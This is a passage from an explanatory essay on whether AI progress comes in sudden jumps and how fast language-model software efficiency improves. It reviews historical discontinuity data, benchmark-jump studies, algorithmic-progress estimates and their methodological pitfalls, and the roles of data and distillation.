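The research group AI Impacts tried to answer this from the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes and bridge spans to chess programs. It measures a jump by how many years early it came:

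jump in years = (new record − last record) / previous yearly progress − years since the last record

For example, suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units is 100 years of progress at that rate. Since five years have passed, it counts as a jump of 95 years. For trends that grow exponentially, the researchers compared growth rates instead of fixed yearly amounts.

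They recorded every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. Many of the trends were noisy or had few data points, so one of the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They called the ones that passed "robust".

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
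|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, because some events caused jumps in more than one trend. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive.

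On average, large robust jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress, which fits Christiano's claim that giant jumps do not account for most progress. But about a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and in those trends the jumps made up 38% of total progress.

### How the cases were chosen

The researchers were looking for jumps, so these figures are too high for technology in general. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they started from about ninety suggestions, from sources including questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and Google Images searches for abrupt graphs. They followed no formal procedure and described their sample as likely to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. The finding that 32% of trends had a large robust jump is therefore at most a loose upper bound for similar trends.

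The trends also overlap. Four are about the height of structures, and four of the ten events come from three trends about crossing the Atlantic. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. It also raises the possibility that only a third of those would pass a stricter test for large and robust jumps, which would lower the share to 8%.

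The size of some jumps depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of Royal Navy ships was growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

Other choices make the count too low for Yudkowsky's purposes. If a technology doesn't improve for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the formula gives a jump of zero. This could happen in a neglected field when somebody finally combines old ideas.

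The thresholds are also very high for a field as fast as AI. With a halving time of 8 months, ten years of progress is a gain of about 33,000 times (15 halvings), and a hundred years is a gain of about 10⁴⁵. The tenfold gain that Yudkowsky thought could start an abrupt change is only 27 months of progress at that rate. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image-recognition errors from 2010 to 2012, but this is weak evidence against jumps of the size he had in mind.

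### Jumps in AI benchmarks

Benchmark records allow a more direct test. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) analyses 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021. It measures each error rate p on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)). On this scale, cutting errors from 2% to 1% counts about as much as cutting them from 20% to 11%.

Improvements shrink as a benchmark ages, but their sizes vary widely around that trend. At a given stage, the range that should contain 95% of improvements spans a factor of about 54. About one improvement in 50 should be roughly seven times the typical size or larger, and about 2% of the statistical model's errors were that large. Benchmarks in the data averaged fewer than four improvements each, so a forecaster following 14 such benchmarks would expect to see about one jump this large.

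The fitted distribution also implies that, at a given stage, the largest 2% of improvements would supply about 15% of the total gain, and the largest 10% nearly 40%. Most progress would still come from the other 90%, as Christiano expects, but a forecast that allowed only for typical improvements would miss much of the gain.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, sorted 1,079 record curves from language and vision benchmarks into three groups by overall shape. In 460 the record rose fairly continuously, in 378 it soon levelled off, and in 241 (about 22%) it stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply. This is a rougher measure of jumps, because the method puts every curve in the group it most resembles, even if its late rise is mild.

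Neither study separates central methods from peripheral ones, so they don't help with Yudkowsky's first argument. They also mix crowded benchmarks with neglected ones. Under Yudkowsky's fourth argument, anyone who counts the many ordinary improvements on neglected benchmarks as evidence for Christiano's view must also count the jumps on those benchmarks as evidence against it. Both datasets end before the recent large language models.

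### Evidence that graphs hide important changes

The historical cases give the third argument the most support. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that many innovations that people regard as momentous caused no clear jump. Penicillin caused no clear jump in the trend of US deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked. After the printing press was invented, the number of books was not clearly further ahead of its trend than in nearby centuries, but it began to double every 43 years instead of every 104.

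AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom, is a less extreme case. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead of the trend in raw error rate, 4 on a logarithmic scale, or 6 using the reciprocal of the error rate. The jump is easy to see on a graph but gives little idea of how much later work would build on the same approach.

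Competition for record benchmark scores may hide some advances. *researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that researchers trying to beat the best score act as a control system that keeps the curve smooth. It gives the example of batch normalization, which stabilizes the signals inside a network during training. Removing it would greatly harm current systems, yet the curve of the best image-recognition scores looks smooth.

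Some jumps in a record follow steady progress that the record did not reflect. Early aeroplanes improved year by year, but ships kept the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because no plane could fly that far. In 1919 a plane made the crossing, and the record speed jumped about fourfold. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have crossed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, because it flew about as fast as the fastest liners of 1909.

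This resembles Yudkowsky's story about cheetahs, because the winning technology looked useless for the purpose until it passed a threshold. It also suggests how trend forecasters could do better. Grace points out that someone who compared the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted the jump in speed that intercontinental missiles brought, since a missile must fly extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. They would have had to follow rockets while planes still held the record.

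### Evidence on neglect

The evidence on the second argument is mixed. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps become rarer when people put more effort directly into improving a metric. The best clue is that 11 of the 16 trends AI Impacts classed as product features had a large jump, while none of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose did. Product features, such as the size of ships, are desirable but not the main purpose of the work. Christiano would expect this pattern if people work harder on what they care about most, though six trends is a very small sample.

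Some of the ten events fit the idea of a neglected frontier. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* mainly because he thought such a ship would be a good thing, and the businessman Cyrus Field kept the telegraph project going through repeated failures. Other events don't fit it, since several crews were competing for a large cash prize when the first plane flew non-stop across the Atlantic, and the Manhattan Project, which produced the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. There was a jump in explosives despite this heavy investment because physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission and the money came all at once.

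Ott and colleagues report that in an analysis of 25 popular AI benchmarks by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, long-term collaborations between universities and companies such as Google and Facebook dominated the record jumps. That counts against the idea that small outside teams make most of the jumps on well-known benchmarks, but the analysis covered only popular benchmarks, so it can't show how often those teams make jumps elsewhere.

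## How fast AI software usually improves

The examples so far have used a halving time of 8 months, from a 2024 study of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most later estimates are shorter. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the published range at 3× to 60× a year. A fourfold gain would take fifteen months at 3× a year and four months at 60×, so anyone who judges results by the usual rate needs to know where these estimates come from.

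Researchers estimate the rate of software progress in two main ways. They track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a chosen capability, or fit an equation that relates the capability of many models to their compute and release dates.

### Following the cheapest model

In the first method, the researcher chooses a fixed score and records the training compute of the first model to reach it. She then goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that reached the score with less compute than any before it. On a graph of the logarithm of compute against date, these models should lie near a falling line, and its slope gives the halving time.

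Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained published image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each one took to match AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved about 1.7× a year.

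Hernandez and Brown's trend line goes through only six networks, and the total gain depends on small decisions. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the training schedule of the newer networks, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

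Errors of this size matter less over seven years, since a total gain of 30× is still 1.6× a year. They can ruin an estimate over a short period, and studies of language models have to use short periods because most benchmarks soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, partly solved this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. When the same models are tested on an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much the two differ in difficulty. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the original scale, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year.

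They then followed the cheapest model within capability bands 0.3 units wide, and fitted a line in each band that had at least three record-holders. The ten bands contained 6 to 12 models each. The lines gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. Two bands that overlapped by two thirds gave 300× and 10×. The researchers considered the method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix.

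Comparing models from different companies can make software progress look implausibly fast. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. It is much more likely that OpenAI, which made GPT-5, was already using compute more efficiently than xAI, which made Grok 4.

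Aaron Scher relied on this method more heavily in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He took models from 2023 to 2025, scored them with an index from Artificial Analysis, and fitted a line at each of several score levels. The median slope was 16× a year, and the average, using weights he chose by judgement, was about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The *Rosetta Stone* paper's lead author, Anson Ho, notes in a February 2026 Epoch AI essay that one of Scher's score levels gave 30,000× a year.

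Errors in the compute figures also tend to push these estimates up. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. If they estimate a recent model's compute far too low, the model becomes a record-holder and makes the line steeper, but if they estimate it too high, the model usually drops out of the calculation.

### Fitting an equation to many models

The second method also includes models that set no record. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu applied it to a hundred computer vision models. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), they report a halving time of 9 months, or 2.5× a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found.

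The 8-month figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text) from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate.

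They then added software progress by assuming that parameters and text become more useful each year. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × e^(gt) parameters, and D pieces of text do the work of D × e^(ht) pieces. The researchers looked for the values of g, h and the other constants that best matched the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the halving time in years is

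ln 2 / (g + h)

The best estimate of g + h was about 0.99, which gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year. Later papers usually round this to 3×. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. A recalculation with updated data, listed in Ho's Epoch AI essay, widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2–6×, close to the original interval.

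*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that this approach needs a lot of good data and a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation by testing how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. Versions in which software progress changed the exponents α and β did almost as well as the one they chose, so they could not tell from the data whether efficiency gains are the same at every scale of training.

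Another difficulty is that newer models usually have better software and also use more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to separate the two by first comparing models with the same software. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, and assumed that capability within a generation depends only on compute:

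C = k ln F + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, b is the quality of its software, and k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in ln(F). The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, so the main estimate of software progress is 6× a year.

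The value of k comes from only twelve models. Estimating it from one Llama generation at a time gives 5×, 4× or 20× a year. The 20× estimate comes from Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain why it differed from the others. Allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Estimating k from all the models gives 2.7× a year, which is probably too low because the newer models' better software makes compute look more useful than it is. A simple regression on compute and date gives 20× a year.

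*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a different measure of capability, the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Within two families of models, multiplying training compute by x multiplied the time horizon by about x^0.454.

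Time horizons doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3× a year. Effective compute would have to grow about 14× a year (3.3^(1/0.454)) to produce that increase. If training compute grew fourfold a year, software must have supplied the remaining 3.5×. This is a rough version of the paper's calculation, which also gives 3.5×, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×.

The result is sensitive to the trend in time horizons. METR has found that the doubling time may have changed to 4 months in 2024. With that figure and the same assumptions about compute, the rough calculation gives about 24× a year.

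### Differences between laboratories

In the equation from the 2024 study, software quality depends only on the date, which implies that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction.

Suppose a model's score rises by one point whenever its effective compute grows tenfold. Last year laboratory A used 100 units of training compute and laboratory B used 10, but B's software was twice as efficient as A's. Effective compute was therefore 100 units for A and 20 for B, so A scored 0.7 points higher. This year both laboratories used ten times as much compute and doubled the efficiency of their software, so both scores rose by 1.3 points.

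A researcher who assumes that A and B had equally good software will conclude that ten times the compute adds only 0.7 points. She will attribute 0.7 of this year's 1.3 points to compute and the other 0.6 to software. At 0.7 points per tenfold increase, gaining 0.6 points through compute alone would take about 7× as much compute, so she will report software progress of 7× a year. The true figure is 2×.

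Suppose instead that A had the better software. Effective compute last year was then 200 for A and 10 for B, and A scored 1.3 points higher. The researcher will conclude that ten times the compute adds 1.3 points. Since that accounts for all of this year's improvement, she will report no software progress.

Whitfill proved that the estimate is generally too low if laboratories with better software also use more data or compute, and too high if they use less. He could see reasons for either case. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better software may be able to stay ahead with less data.

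The error could be large. In experiments that held the software fixed, the exponent for training data was about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. On a first pass, this suggests that the study overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine. If that factor applied to the whole rate, the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months, and the yearly gain would be 1.1×. But Whitfill stressed that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data. In his simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the laboratories with better software used more data or less. He warned against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

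The estimates based on Llama models and time horizons partly avoid this problem, because they measure the effect of compute among models with the same software. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) instead fitted an equation with separate terms for the major developers, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so the assumption of equal software was badly wrong.

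Mertens and colleagues estimated that the progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in their data. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5× a year. This is close to the 2024 estimate, even though they allowed for lasting differences between developers. However, they found differences of more than 40× between models from the same company. If companies decide how much compute to use partly based on how good a model's software is, some of the bias remains. Whitfill suggests that researchers could avoid this problem by running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or by finding cases where something unrelated to software quality changed how much compute developers used.

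### What each figure measures

Scher's estimate and most of the trend lines fitted to the models that used the least compute measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. This is the right comparison when a small developer matches last year's best model with a fraction of its compute. It is less informative about frontier progress, which is how much more capability the leading developers can get from a given amount of compute as software improves.

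Catch-up progress can be faster because later developers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho's Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the earlier model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and it doesn't show that anyone could have built a better model than BERT with the same compute.

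In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. Shared progress was about 3.5× a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a low score on the study's benchmark fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, or roughly 7× a year. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or about 90× a year.

If a new model beats an older one that used about the same compute, a forecaster should compare the improvement with the usual yearly gain in capability at fixed compute. The main estimate in *Rosetta Stone* implies a gain of about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Ho, Denain and colleagues also compared models of similar compute directly and found a median of 0.4. Most of the uncertainty in converting such a gain into compute comes from dividing by k. A gain of 0.3 units is worth about 4× the compute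 if k is 0.22, but 12× if k is 0.12.

Inference price, the cost of running a finished model, is a separate measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen. For models that anyone can download and run, they attributed about 1.3× a year to cheaper hardware and about 3× to software. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the software part was 3.22×, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×. Together with cheaper hardware, this makes the total fall about 4× a year. The rate depended strongly on the benchmark score.

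These figures help in judging claims that a task has become cheaper to run. They don't show how much less compute developers need for training, since a developer can spend more on training a small model and save money each time someone uses it. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns against directly comparing a rate for inference costs with one for training efficiency.

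Training costs in dollars are also a poor measure of software progress. Hernandez and Brown mention a contest in which the cost of training an image-recognition network to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Their own measurements showed only a tenfold fall in the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. Cheaper cloud services, newer chips and better use of those chips also reduced the cost.

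### How much the estimates agree

The table converts halving times and growth rates into yearly factors.

| Source | Period of data | Domain | Quantity | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | Training compute to match AlexNet | 1.7× | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | From 2012 | Image recognition | Training compute at fixed performance | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
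| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Language models, before fine-tuning | Training compute at fixed loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Language models, many benchmarks | Training compute at fixed capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Software tasks | Training compute at fixed time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
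| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Language models, one benchmark | Shared progress in training compute | About 3.5× | Not given |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Language models, many benchmarks | Catch-up in training compute | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%), around a best guess of 20× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Science questions | Inference price, without hardware gains | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
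| Ho's Epoch AI essay | Early 2026 | Language models | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Every interval includes the range from 2× to 6×, so the estimates don't contradict one another. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the studies use Epoch AI's figures for training compute and Ho led two of them. The studies also measure different things, so averaging the rows would not give a more precise rate.

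The best evidence that the rate is well above 1× is a direct comparison of two models, which doesn't depend on any of the fitted equations. Ho's Epoch AI essay compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies software progress of 2× to 5× a year. If gpt-oss-20b learned partly from larger models, some of that progress is catch-up progress. But such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with a rate of 1.1× a year, the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill's objection.

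Ho's best guess of 10× is higher than most of the estimates because it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Few companies publish how much compute they spend on this stage, so the other estimates mostly leave out its contribution. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training but published no reasoning for it. Combined with about 3× for the earlier stage, that would make about 9×. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

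Some of the measured gain may also come from training aimed at the benchmarks, which may not improve models as much at other work. Ho considered this a reason to be slightly more sceptical of fast rates. Much of the gain may come from better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations save more compute at larger scales, so the rate for a small model may differ from the rate for a large one, even in the same year.

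The evidence suggests that language model software improves severalfold a year, but it is too imprecise to settle whether the rate is closer to 3× or 10×. How surprising a single result is depends heavily on the rate. A fourfold gain is two years of progress at 2× a year, seven months at 10× and about four months at 50×. Achieving it in one year would be faster than usual if the usual rate is 2×, but slower than usual if it is 10× or 50×. A hundredfold gain in a year would be faster than every rate in Ho's interval.

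## What the measured rate of improvement consists of

It is fair to compare a new result with a yearly rate of improvement only if both come from the same kind of gain. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three every year for six years, and nearly all of the reduction came from better training text. A new network design that cut compute by a factor of three in one year would match the average, but it would still be unusual because network designs had hardly improved in those six years.

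*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to break the usual rate down into particular innovations. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began with the 2024 study of language models that found the 8-month halving time. They estimate that this rate implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

### Removing one improvement at a time

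They started with ablations on small Transformers, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute training then took to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), the method for tracking word order, and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training). Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

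The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains suggests that the Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured only 7.9 times. A forecaster who multiplies the gains reported in different papers can overestimate the total in the same way.

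The tested changes, even combined with other researchers' estimates for untested ones, account for less than a 100× improvement at this small scale. Over eleven years, that is at most about 1.5× a year.

### Gains that grow with compute

They then repeated the comparison with networks of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. Besides LSTMs and modern Transformers, they trained "Retro Transformers", in which they changed four components back to older versions. For each design they fitted a curve to the lowest loss it reached with each amount of compute:

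L = 1.9 + A / C^α

L is the loss, and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The LSTM's loss falls more slowly, so the LSTM gets further behind as the networks grow. To match the loss that the modern Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute. To match the lower loss that the Transformer reaches with about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, it needs 29 times as much. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) According to the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage is proportional to its compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each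 tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

A change whose compute savings vary with scale is called a scale-dependent innovation. The modern and Retro Transformers have almost the same scaling exponent (α), so the newer components reduce the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the network about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Researchers call the newer rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model that Hoffmann's team trained with it.

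The older advice did little harm to small models. By the formula in the paper, correcting it saves a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the small effect at small scales is partly why nobody found the mistake earlier. Finding it also required a series of very expensive training runs.

### How an unchanged algorithm can appear to improve

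Capability can be plotted against training compute on a graph where each step along the horizontal compute axis is a tenfold increase. An old method and a new one each appear as a rising line, with the new line to the left. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute efficiency gain. This gain is the same at every level of capability if the lines are parallel, and grows with capability if the new line is steeper.

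Suppose a developer switches to the steeper line in 2018, at a point where the gain is 20×. Over the next seven years she uses more compute but changes nothing else, and by 2025 the gain is 200×. A researcher who compares her models with the old method will report that efficiency improved tenfold after 2018, or about 1.4× a year, even though the algorithm stayed the same. Byrnes uses a similar example to argue that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of how researchers calculated it.

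To see how much of the 22,000× this could explain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360× over LSTMs, which is about 2.1× a year since 2012. Gains multiply, so their shares of the total only add up on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
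|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore supply 88% of the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for. That total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× gain the paper tries to explain. The gap was only about 3× in an earlier version, whose abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives a total of 6,930×.

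It is less certain that the 2024 study counted gains from growing compute as software progress. If only compute had changed since 2018, two Transformers trained with the same compute in 2019 and 2023 would perform equally well, and an equation fitted to enough such pairs would show no software progress. But the study's data contained few such pairs. Ho, who led the study, accepts in his Epoch AI essay that statistical estimates like his tend to assume that gains from better software don't depend on scale.

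The measured rate also depends on which older method a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that are identical except that each has more compute than the last. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text and roughly halves the compute needed. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays at 2×. A forecaster who expects another 63% next year may be right about the comparison with LSTMs, but few people still train LSTMs, and next year's model may have no better software than this year's.

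These findings give some support to both sides of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Two changes in eleven years accounted for most of the improvement, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few methods matter far more than the rest. But much of the benefit came gradually as budgets grew, which would produce the smooth trend Christiano relies on.

If the findings are right, the usual rate of software progress would fall once training compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that the influence of such algorithms is weak evidence against using past software progress to predict how much more there will be.

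### Doubts about the extrapolation

The largest networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards. Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay that the original experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the extrapolation ran to 10²³. The lines could bend anywhere in between. He would like the experiment repeated with far more compute, but he understood that the team could not afford it.

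Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction to see how much their total would change. When the altered curve had to pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that restriction, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the breakdown is more reliable than the total.

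The LSTM's measured slope may also be too shallow. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, but they have published little on scaling up LSTMs. With enough effort, someone might find settings that narrow the gap. Similarly, the older optimizer SGD long seemed much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

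The study leaves out post-training and anything invented after mid-2023, such as the methods behind reasoning models. Its sample also consists of innovations that had lasted. An innovation that helped only small models would probably have been abandoned, so the sample contains few gains that shrink with scale.

Scale-dependent algorithms don't explain the most recent progress well. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

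### How much comes from better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explains a large share of what researchers call algorithmic progress. He says that Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic text (text written by other AI models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions much like those in the benchmarks.

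Millidge also points to what companies pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he could tell. He compares the result of this spending to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child coached for an exam from birth will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen one.

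Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the gain without data, which appears to conflict with this, but they measured loss on ordinary text, as did the 2024 study. Training on thousands of exam questions may greatly improve a model's exam results without making it much better at predicting web pages. One of the paper's co-authors made this point in a reply to Millidge's essay, adding that the paper doesn't show how much data contributed to capabilities in general. A rate based on loss may therefore leave out most of the data progress that a rate based on benchmarks includes.

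Millidge proposed settling the question by training an old and a new architecture on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. He expected data to account for most of the difference. Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

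Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, or 1.51× a year. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× a year. Here too, multiplying the two gains overstates their combined effect. The product would be 44×, but when Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

So data mattered more, at least in small models and on these benchmarks. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from mediocre text. They also think newer recipes help mainly by making very large training runs possible, since older designs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A small experiment can't measure that benefit.

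The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the much smaller 2019 collection of web pages, but it might have done better on a test of legal or scientific knowledge. Patel and Han also used only public text, most of it from the same scrape of the web, so their result doesn't cover the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge considers so important.

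### Distillation

Distillation can look like rapid software progress even if nobody improves the method. Suppose that every year a company distils its best model into a small one of fixed size. If the large model improves because the company spent more compute on it, the small model will improve as well. On a graph of small models, this year's will beat last year's at the same running cost. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling by about 3× a year.

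Ho explains in his Epoch AI essay that distillation reduces the compute needed to match existing models but doesn't raise the highest capability available. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can't turn another 10²⁵ FLOP into a better model than that run produced, because there is no better model to learn from. Ho thinks this limit may not be strict in practice, since OpenAI could have used its larger model GPT-4.5 to help train o3, one of its leading models at the time.

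### Evidence from a training contest

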